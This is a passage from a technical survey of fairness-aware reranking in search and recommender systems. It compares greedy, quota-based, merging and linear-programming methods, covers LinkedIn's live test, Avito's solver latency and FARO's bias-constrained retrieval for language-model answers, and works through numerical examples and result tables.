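The platform only has to store a table of percentiles for each group, which it can update between retrainings. But the guarantee depends on recorded outcomes such as clicks, which depend on where the old ranking placed each item. Nandy and colleagues therefore correct for position bias. They also show that the simple method isn't enough for equalised odds, a stricter standard that requires equal score distributions among unsuccessful candidates too. They meet this standard by moving scores at random between intervals, with probabilities calculated by solving an optimisation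 problem.

### Building the list one place at a time

A bonus has the same size whatever already stands at the top of the list. A greedy reranker recalculates the advantage at every place. Sacharidis, Mouratidis and Kleftogiannis (2019), in *A Common Approach for Consumer and Provider Fairness in Recommendations*, give a general form. They score a list $\tau$ by

$$S(\tau) = (1-\lambda)\,U(\tau) + \lambda\,F(\tau),$$

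where $U$ is the list's DCG from the base scores, divided by the highest possible value, and $F$ is its closeness to a target:

$$F(\tau) = 1 - \frac{D}{D_{\max}} .$$

Here $D$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the target shares and each item class's share of exposure in the list. The formula would be undefined for a class with no items in the list, so the calculation first mixes 1% of the target into the list's shares.

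The kind of fairness depends on the choice of classes and target. In Harald Steck's "Calibrated Recommendations" (2018), the classes are film genres and the target is the user's own history, so someone who spends 70% of their time on one genre should get 70% of their recommendations from it. If the classes are providers and the target is equal shares, the same formula describes provider fairness.

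At each place, the basic greedy procedure calculates $S$ for the list with each remaining candidate added in turn, and keeps the best candidate. For $k$ places, $n$ candidates and $K$ classes, this takes roughly $k \times n \times K$ operations.

In the four-item example with a target of equal shares, the first place goes to a1, because an item from either group would leave the list equally far from the target and a1 has the highest score. The second place goes to b1 if $\lambda$ is above about 0.07. The third goes to a2, or to b2 if $\lambda$ is above about 0.80. The result is then a1, b1, b2, a2, the list that no fixed bonus could produce. The greedy rule can produce it because group B's advantage is large while the list contains only a1 and shrinks once b1 is added.

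A greedy rule can't undo an early choice, so it may miss the list with the highest $S$. Sacharidis and colleagues reduce this risk with a method they call PREFIX. It builds one list greedily from scratch, then builds others that keep the first item of the original list, the first two, the first three and so on, and fills their remaining places greedily. It returns the best of these lists. For a list of 20, it fills 210 places instead of 20.

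PREFIX was tested on the film dataset MovieLens 20M with lists of 20 films. In one test the target was equal shares for all genres, and the main competitor was FAR, the reranker from *Personalizing Fairness-aware Re-ranking*.

| Method | Utility (base scores) | NDCG (held-out behaviour) | Fairness |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reranking | 1.000 | 0.110 | 0.671 |
| FAR, λ = 0.5 | 0.990 | 0.087 | 0.837 |
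| FAR, λ = 1 | 0.979 | 0.083 | 0.852 |
| PREFIX, λ = 0.5 | 0.980 | 0.073 | 0.891 |

PREFIX is clearly fairer than FAR at the same utility, and Sacharidis and colleagues conclude that it is more effective. But their trade-off curves measure utility with the base recommender's scores. On held-out behaviour, PREFIX lost a third of the recommender's NDCG, even though utility fell by only 2%. FAR was more accurate by NDCG but less fair, so neither method is better overall.

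Accuracy held up better when the target was each user's own mix of genres. With λ at 0.5, PREFIX raised fairness from 0.799 to 0.957 and kept a held-out NDCG of 0.100. Steck's method at the same setting was slightly fairer, at 0.968, but its NDCG was 0.072. A user's history probably predicts their choices better than an equal mix of genres does, so correcting towards it discards fewer films they would have chosen.

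### Quotas at every point in the list

A quota rule sorts each group by score and merges the sorted groups so that no group falls below a minimum. A minimum for the whole list is often too weak. Zehlike and colleagues give an example in which a university has eight applicants, four of them women, and interviews four in ranked order. The top four by score are two men, a woman and another man. Requiring two women among the four replaces the last man with a woman, but men still hold the first two places. Requiring proportional representation in every prefix (the first two, the first three and so on) moves the higher-scoring woman up to second place. In this example, the whole-list requirement lowers DCG by 2.7%, and the prefix requirement lowers it by a further 0.4 percentage points.

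The best-known quota method comes from Zehlike, Hajian and colleagues (2017), in *FA\*IR*. It treats a list as fair if chance could plausibly explain any shortfall. Suppose each place goes to the protected group with probability $p$. The probability of at most $t$ protected candidates in the first $k$ places is

$$F(t;k,p) = \sum_{i=0}^{t} \binom{k}{i} p^i (1-p)^{k-i},$$

and the list passes if this probability is above a threshold $\alpha$ at every $k$. With $p = 0.5$ and $\alpha = 0.1$, a list with no protected candidates in the first three places still passes, because that has a probability of 0.125. With none in the first four, the probability falls to 0.0625 and the list fails. The same calculation requires two protected candidates by the seventh place and three by the ninth.

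The algorithm turns these minimums into a table. At each place it takes the best remaining candidate from either group, unless the table requires a protected one. Preparing and merging the two queues takes on the order of $n + k \log k$ steps. If there are enough protected candidates, the list meets every minimum and keeps each group in score order. Among the lists that do so, it minimises the largest score gap by which any candidate loses out to a less qualified one. This guarantee concerns the worst-treated individual, whereas NDCG averages over the whole list.

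Because FA\*IR tests every prefix, a fair list has many chances to fail. At the settings above, a list of ten drawn by fair coin tosses fails at least one test with a probability of about 13%, rather than the intended 10%. FA\*IR therefore calculates a stricter threshold for each test to keep the overall rate at the intended level. For a list of 100 with $p = 0.5$, the threshold falls from 0.1 to 0.021.

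The coin-toss model also assumes an unlimited supply of candidates, while a reranker receives a fixed set. *hyperFA\*IR* (2025) replaces the binomial distribution with the hypergeometric, which describes drawing without replacement. This can change whether a list passes the test. For example, if ten of 20 candidates are protected and three of those ten appear in the top ten places, the binomial probability of three or fewer is 0.172, so the list passes a single test at the 0.1 level. The hypergeometric probability is 0.089, so the list fails.

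Zehlike, Hajian and colleagues compared FA\*IR with an older method that, like LinkedIn's percentiles, matches the groups' score distributions and then sorts. On German credit data, both raised the share of under-25s in the top 100 from 9% to 15%. NDCG, calculated from the original scores, was 0.9983 with FA\*IR and 0.9952 with the older method. In a ranking of 40 market analysts from the job site XING, FA\*IR changed nothing because the original order already passed its test. The older method reordered the same people, and NDCG fell to 0.942. Because FA\*IR tolerates shortfalls that could be due to chance, it can end below its target. In a top 1,000 drawn from American criminal-justice records, it reached 46% African Americans against a target of 50%.

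*Fairness-Aware Ranking in Search & Recommendation Systems* (Geyik, Ambler and Kenthapadi, 2019) describes LinkedIn's quota rules, which handle several groups and make no allowance for random variation. If group $a$ has a target share $p_a$, the first $k$ places must include at least $p_a k$ of its candidates, rounded down. With a target of 50%, the top ten must therefore include at least five, whereas FA\*IR's minimum would be three or fewer.

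Their simplest rule, DetGreedy, fills one place at a time. If any groups are about to fall below their minimums, it takes the best candidate from those groups. Otherwise it takes the best candidate from any group that has not reached its maximum, which is $p_a k$ rounded up. With two or three groups this never breaks a minimum, provided the candidates don't run out, but with four it can. Suppose groups C and D each have a target of 35%, and groups E and F 15% each. If the two highest-scoring candidates are one from E and one from F, they take the first two places. By the third place, C and D must each have one candidate, but only one place is left.

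DetConstSort avoids this by looking ahead and revising its earlier choices:

1. It counts upwards until some group's minimum rises. In the example this happens at three, when C and D each need one candidate.
2. It puts the best unused candidate from each of those groups in the next free place, and records the lowest place that candidate may occupy. Here that is third.
3. It moves each new candidate up past lower-scoring ones, but stops if the next swap would push someone below their limit.
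4. It continues counting. C and D need a second candidate each at six, and E and F need their first at seven.

The higher-scoring of the two candidates from E and F ends up first. The other stops at fourth, because moving higher would push a candidate from C or D below third place. DetConstSort always meets the minimums if there are enough candidates, and its swaps take at most on the order of $k^2$ steps.

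Geyik and colleagues tested the rules on a million simulated rankings for each number of groups from two to ten. DetGreedy had the highest NDCG but broke more minimums as the number of groups grew. DetConstSort met every minimum but had somewhat lower NDCG. The simulation drew every group's scores from the same distribution. Real quotas are likely to reduce NDCG more where groups' average scores differ.

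### LinkedIn's live test

LinkedIn tried its approach in LinkedIn Recruiter, a search tool for employers. The live system used DetGreedy because it is simple and its guarantee holds for an attribute with as few categories as gender. For each search, the target was the gender distribution among all candidates who met the recruiter's criteria. In a three-week test in 2018 with hundreds of thousands of users, a randomly chosen half saw reranked results and the rest saw candidates in order of the model's scores.

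| Measure | Score order | Reranked |
|---|---|---|
| Searches that met the minimum for every gender | 33% | 95% |
| Average skew of the least represented gender, top 100 | −0.259 | −0.011 |
| Messages sent by recruiters | baseline | within 1% |
| Messages accepted by candidates | baseline | within 1% |

Skew is the natural logarithm of a group's actual share divided by its target share. The original skew corresponds to about 77% of the target share, and the new skew to about 99%. Neither change in messages was statistically significant. LinkedIn extended the reranker to all Recruiter users worldwide.

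The randomised design and large sample make this much stronger evidence on user behaviour than a test on old data. The two fairness results mainly confirm that the algorithm achieved its stated goal for representation in the results, and the published figures don't establish any benefit beyond that. The message counts are totals, so they show that recruiters remained about as active, but not whether women received more messages or job offers.

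There is little evidence of the reranker's use after 2019. *When Fair Ranking Meets Uncertain Inference* (2021) uses DetConstSort as its benchmark and describes the deployment by quoting LinkedIn's 2019 account. That account shows that the reranker was in use in 2019, but not how long LinkedIn kept it.

### Merging two rankings, or swapping items

Another approach makes two rankings, one by relevance and one by fairness, and merges them. Two of the three rerankers in *Joint Evaluation of Fairness and Relevance in Recommender Systems with Pareto Frontier* use this approach. Both rerank each user's top 25 items and define fairness by coverage, which is how often an item appears across all users' top-ten lists.

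Borda Count gives each item points for its place in the relevance ranking and for its place in a ranking that puts the least-covered items first, then sorts by the total. CombMNZ rescales each item's relevance score and coverage to run from 0 to 1, adds the relevance score to 1 minus the coverage, and multiplies the sum by how many of the two rankings have the item in their top ten. Once the coverage counts exist, both methods need little more computation than a sort.

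Greedy Substitution works on all users' lists together. It pairs the most frequently recommended items with the least frequently recommended ones and calculates how much predicted relevance each swap would lose. It then makes the swaps that lose the least first, replacing up to a quarter of all recommendations. The original version recalculated everything after each swap, which was too slow for the larger datasets, so the researchers sorted the possible swaps only once. The method still needs every user's list in advance, whereas online methods such as the min-regularizer, which favours the providers with the least exposure so far, can work as users arrive.

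These are the results for the most accurate recommender on the music dataset Lastfm and for one of the recommenders on MovieLens 20M, with NDCG calculated from held-out behaviour:

| Reranker | Lastfm: NDCG | Lastfm: Gini | MovieLens: NDCG | MovieLens: Gini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.261 | 0.872 | 0.158 | 0.960 |
| Greedy Substitution | 0.252 | 0.840 | 0.152 | 0.951 |
| Borda Count | 0.170 | 0.748 | 0.116 | 0.926 |
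| CombMNZ | 0.115 | 0.728 | 0.098 | 0.914 |

On Lastfm, Greedy Substitution reduced NDCG by 3%, Borda Count by 35% and CombMNZ by 56%. CombMNZ was only slightly fairer than Borda Count, despite the larger drop in NDCG.

The contrast is sharpest on Jester, a dataset of jokes. Rampisela reports that Borda Count cut one recommender's NDCG there from 0.496 to 0.336, while Greedy Substitution left it at 0.496 and hardly changed fairness. The Gini scores given earlier for Jester's most accurate recommender show the same pattern. Greedy Substitution swaps only the most and least popular items, and Jester has just 100 jokes, so few may have qualified.

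Borda Count loses so much accuracy because it ignores the size of the gaps between scores. If the most relevant of 25 candidates is also the most covered, it gets 25 points for relevance and one for fairness. If the least relevant is the least covered, it gets one point for relevance and 25 for fairness, so the two tie at 26 however far apart their scores are. Greedy Substitution avoids this by making the swaps that lose the least predicted relevance. On Lastfm, it lost about 0.003 of NDCG for every 0.01 it took off the Gini index, compared with 0.007 for Borda Count. Greedy Substitution's rate would probably worsen with further swaps, because it starts with those that lose the least relevance.

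Its gain on Lastfm was not large in absolute terms either. Switching to MultiVAE, another recommender in the same test, would have achieved almost the same result, since it had an NDCG of 0.247 and a Gini index of 0.839 without reranking.

Comparing an optimiser only with Borda Count or CombMNZ will make the optimiser look good, because both lose accuracy that other methods keep while also needing little computation. A better baseline would account for the size of the score gaps and have an adjustable strength, as a tuned bonus or a greedy weighted sum does.

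### Why platforms use them, and what they depend on

Geyik and colleagues give practical reasons for correcting the list after scoring. The same component works with any model, so it can stay in place when the model is replaced. Platforms often apply business rules after scoring, such as removing candidates who already work for the recruiter's company, and a correction made last can take these into account. Engineers can also build the correction as a separate service without changing the training system. A recruiter who knows the gender balance of a talent pool can see the same balance in the results, which Geyik and colleagues considered easier to explain than a significance test. They also judged that solving a linear programme for each search would be too slow for their service, because the number of variables grows with the square of the number of candidates.

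All of these methods depend on the candidates they receive. FA\*IR can guarantee a full list of $k$ only if there are enough protected candidates. If they run out, the lower part of the list may break the rule. LinkedIn's search has two scoring stages, and LinkedIn reranked the candidates to meet its quota after each, so that the first stage, which uses less computation, could not remove most of one gender before the second began. Any platform with several scoring stages could do the same, although it would have to run the correction on much longer lists.

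Quotas and group bonuses also require data on each person's group. LinkedIn used inferred gender, which is sometimes wrong. Suppose 30% of candidates are women and the system mislabels one in five women and one in five men. If a reranker fills 30 of 100 places with people labelled as women, the list will contain about 26 women, assuming the people chosen are typical of those with their label. If men have higher scores on average, the number will be lower still, because men mislabelled as women will tend to outrank actual women for the reserved places.

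Healy, in *CO\*IR* (2024), suggests that missing labels may be one reason why few companies have adopted FA\*IR. By January 2024, FA\*IR's free implementation, *FairSearch* (2019), had 13 stars on GitHub, seven of them from people in industry. Stars are a poor measure of use, but 13 is very few for a tool that is ready to install. Another possible reason, according to Healy, is that FA\*IR sets no lower limit on the quality of a list.

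Healy's own greedy reranker addresses both problems. It divides each item's exposure so far by its relevance, so it needs no group labels. At each place, it first tries the item with the lowest ratio and keeps it if the list could still reach a minimum NDCG with the most relevant remaining items in the places below. Otherwise, it tries the item with the next lowest ratio. Suppose the four-item list has appeared once in its original order and the minimum is 0.95. Item b1 has the lowest ratio, and the second list can begin with it because b1, a1, a2, b2 has an NDCG of 0.956. Over the two lists, group B receives 46.1% of the exposure. With a minimum of 0.98, b1 can't go first, and the second list becomes a2, a1, b1, b2, which leaves group B with the same 36.3% as before.

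## Constrained and multi-objective optimisation of a list

A platform that uses a bonus has to find out by trial which bonus produces the exposure it wants. A constrained optimiser takes that exposure as an input and finds the most accurate ranking that provides it. This needs more computation, and the result is often a set of rankings with probabilities attached rather than a single ranking.

### The exposure linear programme

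Twenty items can stand in more than two billion billion different orders, so no system can compare them all. Singh and Joachims avoid the problem by solving for probabilities instead of an order. Let $P_{ij}$ be the probability that item $i$ stands in position $j$, $s_i$ the item's base score and $v_j$ the discount of the position. The linear programme is

$$
\begin{aligned}
\max_P \quad & \sum_i \sum_j s_i\, P_{ij}\, v_j \\
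\text{subject to} \quad & \sum_j P_{ij} = 1 \ \text{ for every item } i, \\
& \sum_i P_{ij} = 1 \ \text{ for every position } j, \\
& 0 \le P_{ij} \le 1, \\
& \sum_i \sum_j f_i\, P_{ij}\, v_j = h .
\end{aligned}
$$

The first line is the expected DCG. The next two ensure that every item has a position and every position holds one item, which makes the table of probabilities doubly stochastic. The last line is the fairness requirement, in which $f_i$ sets how item $i$'s exposure counts and $h$ is the target. The objective and constraints are linear in the unknown probabilities, so standard solvers can find the exact optimum. Without the last line, the solution is the list sorted by base score.

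To give groups A and B equal average exposure, $f_i$ is 1 divided by the size of A for items in A, minus 1 divided by the size of B for items in B, and $h$ is 0. For the four-item list used so far (a1 0.9, a2 0.8, b1 0.7, b2 0.5), the solution is:

| Item | Position 1 | Position 2 | Position 3 | Position 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a1 | 0.406 | 0.594 | 0 | 0 |
| a2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| b1 | 0.594 | 0.406 | 0 | 0 |
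| b2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Each group gets exactly half of the exposure, and the expected NDCG is 0.971. No single list can split exposure equally, because 50% is not one of the six shares that group B can have. The most accurate single list that gives B at least half is b1, a1, a2, b2, with an NDCG of 0.956.

### From probabilities to lists

Users need to see a list, not a table of probabilities. The Birkhoff–von Neumann theorem states that every doubly stochastic table is a weighted average of ordinary rankings. The usual way to find them is as follows:

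1. Choose a ranking that puts every item in a position where its probability is above zero. One always exists.
2. Take the smallest of the probabilities it uses as the weight of that ranking.
3. Subtract the weight from each of those probabilities, which brings at least one of them to zero.
4. Repeat until nothing is left.

In the example, the first ranking could be a1, b1, a2, b2, with a weight of 0.406. The remaining ranking is then b1, a1, a2, b2, with a weight of 0.594. The platform draws one of these two lists at random, using the weights as probabilities, so the solution is a stochastic ranking.

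A table for $n$ items needs at most $(n-1)^2+1$ rankings, which is 10 for four items and 2,402 for 50. Finding the smallest set of rankings is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every large case quickly. But any valid set has the same expected DCG and exposure. Singh and Joachims suggest tying the draw to the user's identity, so that someone who repeats a search sees the same list.

Most platforms show only the best $k$ of $n$ candidates. *Fairness of Exposure in Light of Incomplete Exposure Estimation* (2022) adapts the method to this case by using a table of $n$ rows and $k$ columns, in which a row may add up to less than 1. The remainder is the probability that users don't see the item. The paper proves that such a table can always be extended to a full doubly stochastic one, so the decomposition still works.

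### What the constraint can express

Singh and Joachims write three fairness rules in this form. One of them, equal average exposure, ignores relevance, so the loss in DCG depends entirely on how far apart the groups' scores are. For the six job applicants described earlier, whose scores are almost equal, the rule lowers DCG by 0.4%. One optimal solution alternates men and women, with a coin toss deciding which group goes first. If the men's scores were 0.82, 0.81 and 0.80 and the women's 0.03, 0.02 and 0.01, the same lists would still be optimal, but DCG would fall by about 21%.

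Another rule makes each group's average exposure proportional to its average relevance. The list a1, b1, a2, b2 almost meets it, since group B has 41.4% of both the total score and the exposure. The third rule makes expected clicks proportional to relevance, with clicks modelled as exposure times relevance. On a sample of 25 news articles from two sources, the original list nearly satisfied the proportional exposure rule, so enforcing it hardly changed DCG. The click rule lowered DCG more, and the equal exposure rule lowered it most.

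Some requirements have no solution. With two items each in groups A and B, A's average exposure can be at most 1.75 times B's, so if A's items were twice as relevant on average, no ranking or mixture of rankings could make exposure proportional to relevance. Singh and Joachims suggest adding items that belong to neither group, which widens the range of possible exposure ratios. A platform could also accept a range of values instead of an exact target.

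A group constraint doesn't control how exposure is divided inside the group. In the four-item solution, b2 is always last, while b1 has an expected exposure of 0.850, higher than the 0.781 of a1, the item with the highest score. The programme raises B's total by promoting b1 because that loses the least DCG. The method also allows constraints on single items, which would prevent this. *Fairness in Ranking under Uncertainty* (2021), for example, sets constraints for every candidate at every position, based on the probability that the candidate deserves to rank that high.

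### Guarantees on average and in each list

The fairness guarantee holds only on average. In the example, B gets 41.4% of the exposure in some lists and 55.9% in the others. The standard deviation of B's share is about 7 percentage points for a single list, and about 0.7 for the average of 100 independent draws. The guarantee therefore means a lot when thousands of employers make the same search, but very little when one employer makes it once. It also relies on the base scores and the assumed discounts. If users pay less attention to the second place than the formula assumes, the groups' real exposure will differ even on average.

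Two papers restrict which lists the system may draw. *Sampling Ex-Post Group-Fair Rankings* (2022) draws at random from lists that meet a minimum and maximum for each group. Its extension to quotas at several points in the list is only a heuristic. *Sampling Individually-Fair Rankings that are Always Group Fair* (2023) combines quotas that hold in every list with guarantees for individuals that hold on average. Quotas that hold in every list suit a platform whose legal duty applies to each result page, but restricting the lists can lower the best attainable DCG and never raises it.

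### Hard quotas for every prefix

Without any randomness, the optimiser has to choose one list. Celis, Straszak and Vishnoi (2017), in *Ranking with Fairness Constraints*, study this problem with quotas for every prefix. Let $x_{ij}$ be 1 if item $i$ takes position $j$ and 0 otherwise, and let $W_{ij}$ be the item's value there, such as $s_i v_j$. The aim is to maximise $\sum_i \sum_j W_{ij} x_{ij}$ while meeting

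$$L_{k\ell} \;\le\; \sum_{j \le k}\ \sum_{i \in P_\ell} x_{ij} \;\le\; U_{k\ell}$$

for every prefix length $k$ and every property $\ell$, where $P_\ell$ is the set of items with that property. Because each $x_{ij}$ must be a whole number, this is an integer programme. Its difficulty depends mostly on how many properties one item can have.

If each item has only one property, such as its provider or the applicant's age band, finding an exact solution takes roughly $n^2m$ steps for $n$ places and $m$ candidates. If the quotas are also all maximums, Celis and colleagues prove that a greedy rule produces an optimal list. The rule fills each place with the best remaining item that doesn't break a maximum, and its running time is proportional to the size of the input.

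With two groups, this result also applies to minimums, because requiring at least four women in the first ten places is the same as allowing at most six men. FA\*IR and LinkedIn's DetGreedy, described in the previous section, follow this greedy rule in this case, so their lists have the highest DCG their quotas allow and an integer solver could not improve on them.

The problem is much harder when items can have several properties. For example, an applicant may count towards quotas for women, people over 50 and people from a particular region. Once items can have three properties, deciding whether any valid list exists is NP-hard. Celis and colleagues prove that, even if a valid list is certain to exist, it is NP-hard to guarantee a value within a factor of about $\Delta/\log\Delta$ of the best, where $\Delta$ is the largest number of properties that any item has.

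They also give a fast approximate method for maximums, which works if there are plenty of suitable items for each place. It goes through all pairs of item and position from the most valuable down, accepts each pair that breaks no rule, and then fills the gaps. The result has at least $1/(\Delta+2)$ of the optimal value, and no count is more than twice its maximum. With three properties, the guarantee is only a fifth of the optimum, which is too weak to be useful for DCG because even a completely reversed list can keep most of the value (88% in the four-item case). Celis and colleagues expect the method to do better in practice.

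Real quotas are often easier to handle than the worst case. Items with the same properties differ only in score, so the best list keeps them in score order, and the algorithm only has to work out which type of item goes in each position. For $q$ types and a list of $n$ items, the number of cases is on the order of $n^q$. Two genders and three age bands make six types, which means about a million cases for a list of ten but more than 15 billion for a list of 50. Overlapping quotas are therefore practical for short lists with few categories.

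Ando and Yokoi (2026), in *Ranking and Rank Aggregation with Matroid Prefix Constraints*, find further easy cases by changing the objective. They look for the valid list that reverses the fewest pairs of items from the original order. A greedy method solves this exactly even for some hierarchical quotas, such as a limit on a region and limits on the cities within it. However, counting pairs ignores score gaps, so reversing items scored 0.9 and 0.1 counts the same as reversing items scored 0.51 and 0.50. They also show that finding the valid list closest to two rankings at once is NP-hard, although it is easy without quotas. A platform that merges a relevance ranking with a fairness ranking under quotas would face this problem if it wanted the exact answer.

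### Weighted sums, limits and searches for the frontier

All these programmes need a fairness requirement fixed in advance. Multi-objective methods are for platforms that would rather see the possible compromises before choosing one. The simplest maximises a weighted sum, such as

$$\mathrm{DCG} + \lambda \times (\text{exposure of group B}),$$

and repeats this for different values of $\lambda$.

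Varying $\lambda$ does not find every point on the frontier. In the four-item case, the list a1, b1, b2, a2 gives B 44.1% of the exposure with a DCG of 1.936, and no other single list gives B that much with a higher DCG. No value of $\lambda$ selects this list, because a1, b1, a2, b2 has a higher sum when $\lambda$ is below 0.2 and b1, a1, a2, b2 has a higher sum when it is above 0.2. At exactly 0.2, both have a sum of 2.169, compared with 2.162 for a1, b1, b2, a2.

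On a graph of DCG against B's exposure, the missing list lies below the straight line that joins those two neighbours. A weighted sum can't find frontier points below such a line. If the list can be drawn at random, mixing the two neighbours in the right proportions also gives B 44.1%, with an expected DCG of 1.943, so the missing list is no longer on the frontier. The weighted sum still doesn't determine the proportions, because the two lists tie at $\lambda = 0.2$. Tkachenko, Dhaouadi and Jedidi (2022), in *Scaling up Ranking under Constraints for Live Recommendations*, give an example in which one of two tied lists meets the constraint and the other breaks it.

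The fairness measure also affects which points a weighted sum misses. If fairness means closeness to equal shares, shares of 44.1% and 55.9% are equally fair, and a1, b1, b2, a2 is the more accurate of the two lists. A large enough weight now selects that list.

Maximising DCG subject to a minimum share for group B avoids this problem. A minimum of 43%, for instance, selects a1, b1, b2, a2 directly. Raising the minimum in small steps traces the whole frontier, including its non-convex parts, but each step requires another constrained optimisation.

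Search methods are useful when the fairness measure doesn't fit a linear programme. Evolutionary algorithms keep a population of lists, combine and alter them at random, and retain those that no other list beats on both accuracy and fairness. Gradient methods can't optimise the order of a list directly, because it changes in discrete steps and has no gradient. They instead adjust the probabilities used to draw lists, so that high-scoring lists become more likely. Vardasbi, Sarvi and de Rijke (2022) do this in *Probabilistic Permutation Graph Search* by learning how likely each pair of items is to change order relative to a reference list. Whenever the search finds a better list, that list becomes the new reference.

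They compared this gradient search with the exposure linear programme on two academic search datasets and one web search dataset, using exposure in proportion to relevance as the fairness goal. With relevance estimated by a model, a version of the linear programme was the fairest on all three, and the gradient search made the lists less fair than the original ranking. With true relevance labels, the gradient search was better than the linear programme on both fairness and NDCG. The linear programme is an exact optimiser, so it should meet its fairness constraint on average whenever a solution exists. Its shortfall may come partly from queries with no solution and from the small number of lists drawn for each query. The gradient search can handle almost any measure of fairness, but unlike the linear programme it can't guarantee the best answer.

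### The value of a known optimum, and its cost

An exact solver can handle many requirements at once and show how much a faster method loses. *Fast and Feasible* (Shirokovskikh, Soboleva and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from the classified-ads site Avito. Its integer programme has the same structure as one for fairness, but it maximises expected revenue while keeping seven other measures, including relevance and protection against fraud, no worse than in the current ranking. A weighted sum would need seven weights, and even well-chosen weights would not guarantee that each search met all seven limits.

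They compared two exact solvers with a genetic algorithm (a type of evolutionary search) and with PermR, their own method. PermR swaps neighbouring items. If every limit holds, it chooses a swap that raises revenue, and if one doesn't, it chooses a swap that helps to repair it. These are the results for a selection of searches with 50 items each:

| Method | Time per search (seconds) | Gain in expected revenue |
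|---|---|---|
| HiGHS, exact | 3.26 (mean) | 6.9% |
| MOSEK, exact, 12 threads | 0.61 (mean) | 6.9% |
| PermR, 10,000 steps | 0.46 (maximum) | 6.0% |
| PermR, 750 steps | 0.04 (maximum) | 4.3% |
| Genetic algorithm | 1.00 (limit) | 3.4% |
| Genetic algorithm | 0.05 (limit) | 0.5% |

Avito allows 0.05 seconds for this step. On 27,000 logged searches of varying length, the exact solution raised expected revenue by 4.1%, PermR by 2.6% within the time limit, and the genetic algorithm by 0.4%. Comparison with the exact solution shows that PermR misses more than a third of the possible gain. In a 14-day live test on about 56 million searches, PermR raised revenue by 2.0%, with a margin of error of 0.4 percentage points. The exact solver was too slow for a live test, so it is unknown how much of its extra gain would hold with real users.

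The 0.05-second limit applies beyond Avito. Tkachenko and colleagues explain that users notice delays of more than about 100 milliseconds, and that sending data over the internet takes part of that time, leaving about 50 milliseconds for the ranking. The exposure linear programme has $n^2$ unknowns, so 50 items need 2,500 and 500 items need 250,000. Showing only the top 20 of 500 candidates reduces the 250,000 to 10,000. According to Tkachenko and colleagues, even a dedicated solver published in 2020 failed with more than 500 items and more than 5 constraints. Avito's measurements show that in 2026 general solvers still took far too long with 50 items and seven constraints, although they stayed within the limit for lists of up to about 20 items.

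Avito's problem requires whole numbers, which makes it harder than the exposure linear programme. *End-to-end Learning for Fair Ranking Systems* (2021) notes that linear programme solvers routinely handle millions of unknowns and can start from the solution to a similar problem. This is a good argument for using them overnight or during training, but it doesn't show that a solver can finish in 50 milliseconds.

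Hoyos-Idrobo (2023), in *Learning to Re-rank with Constrained Meta-Optimal Transport*, argues against solving the programme in advance and storing the lists, because storage grows with the number of searches multiplied by the square of the number of items, and a new search has no stored answer. He trained a neural network to predict the table of probabilities instead. On two academic search datasets, with averages of 7 and 24 items per search, the network was about 6 and 36 times faster than the solver. For most base rankers, it was about as fair as the solver was when allowed a gap of 0.1 between the groups' average exposures. This is a loose standard for the second dataset, where the gap was only about 0.12 before any correction. The network also lacks the exact guarantee, which is one of the main reasons to use an optimiser. Tkachenko and colleagues also use prediction, but only for the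 multiplier of each constraint.

### One constraint across many lists

The computation grows further when a single fairness requirement covers many lists, because changing one list alters how much the others have to change, so the solver has to handle them all together. *Fairness-Aware Retrieval Optimization for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Zhao, Efthymiou and colleagues, 2026) deals with such a case. A language model answers questions using documents retrieved by a search system, and the documents' leaning affects the answers. The researchers used about 200 questions on politics and 220 on notable men and women, each with two equally reasonable answers, one favouring each side. They measured bias from −1 to 1, where 0 means the model favours both sides equally often. The goal was to retrieve the most relevant documents while keeping the predicted bias over all the questions within 0.1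 of zero.

Zhao and colleagues list four drawbacks of a linear programme. It needs an unknown for every combination of question, candidate and place in the list. The shared constraint prevents the solver from treating questions separately. Any change to the questions or the limit means solving everything again, and each run gives only one compromise. The last two drawbacks are less serious than they sound, since solvers can reuse earlier solutions and run again with a different limit.

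Their alternative, FARO, replaces the shared constraint with an adjustment to each document's score. If document $i$ stands in position $p$ for question $q$, its adjusted score is

$$\mathrm{Rel}_{q,i} - \frac{\mu}{|Q|}\, w_p\, a_{q,i},$$

where $\mathrm{Rel}_{q,i}$ is its relevance, $a_{q,i}$ is 1 or −1 depending on which side it favours, $w_p$ is the estimated influence of that position on the answer, and $|Q|$ is the number of questions. For a fixed $\mu$, each question becomes a separate problem of assigning documents to places, which a standard algorithm solves exactly. FARO tries 81 values of $\mu$ and keeps the most relevant result that meets the limit.

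The researchers tested 24 settings, covering four language models and two, three and five documents per question. On a scale from 0 to 1, the linear programme's relevance was never more than 0.021 above FARO's. FARO is a weighted sum and can miss points on the frontier, but with 200 questions whose lists change at different values of $\mu$, the gaps between the points it finds are small. In one setting FARO was clearly ahead, by 0.912 to 0.873. The linear programme allowed fractions of documents and then rounded them to whole ones, so its final lists were not always optimal.

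In two settings with the language model Qwen, the linear programme found no solution, while FARO found one. Zhao and colleagues count this in FARO's favour, but the result is hard to explain, because a programme that allows fractions of documents also allows every choice of whole documents. If FARO's lists met the limit, they were also solutions to the linear programme. The failures probably come from a difference in how the researchers set up the two methods.

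Both methods controlled predicted bias better than measured bias. When the language models answered the questions, measured bias was within 0.1 of zero in 17 of the 24 settings with FARO and in 12 of the 22 settings that the linear programme solved. The optimisers had kept predicted bias within the limit, so most of these misses come from errors in the model that predicts bias, which a better solver would not correct.

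With 20 candidates per question, the linear programme was usually faster, taking 0.07 to 0.34 seconds for the whole set of questions, compared with 0.16 to 0.49 seconds for FARO. Above about 40 candidates, FARO was faster, and the difference grew with the number of candidates and questions.

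## When an adjusted score gives the constrained optimum

FARO replaces a constraint on many lists with an adjustment to each document's score, and usually loses very little relevance. For the exposure linear programme, the same replacement loses no relevance, because the exact solution always consists of lists sorted by the base score plus a fixed bonus, which is the simplest form of rescoring. But the platform has to find the right bonus and break ties in the adjusted score in the right proportions. In short lists, how ties are broken can matter as much as the bonus.

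### Why sorting solves the problem

Suppose group B must receive at least $h$ units of exposure. Let $g_i$ be 1 for items in B and 0 for the rest, and let $E_i = \sum_j P_{ij} v_j$ be the expected exposure of item $i$. The programme maximises $\sum_i s_i E_i$ subject to $\sum_i g_i E_i \ge h$.

Lagrange's method removes the requirement and puts a price $\lambda \ge 0$ on exposure instead. Every unit that B receives above $h$ adds $\lambda$ to the objective, and every missing unit subtracts $\lambda$:

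$$\sum_i s_i E_i + \lambda\Big(\sum_i g_i E_i - h\Big) = \sum_i (s_i + \lambda g_i)\,E_i - \lambda h .$$

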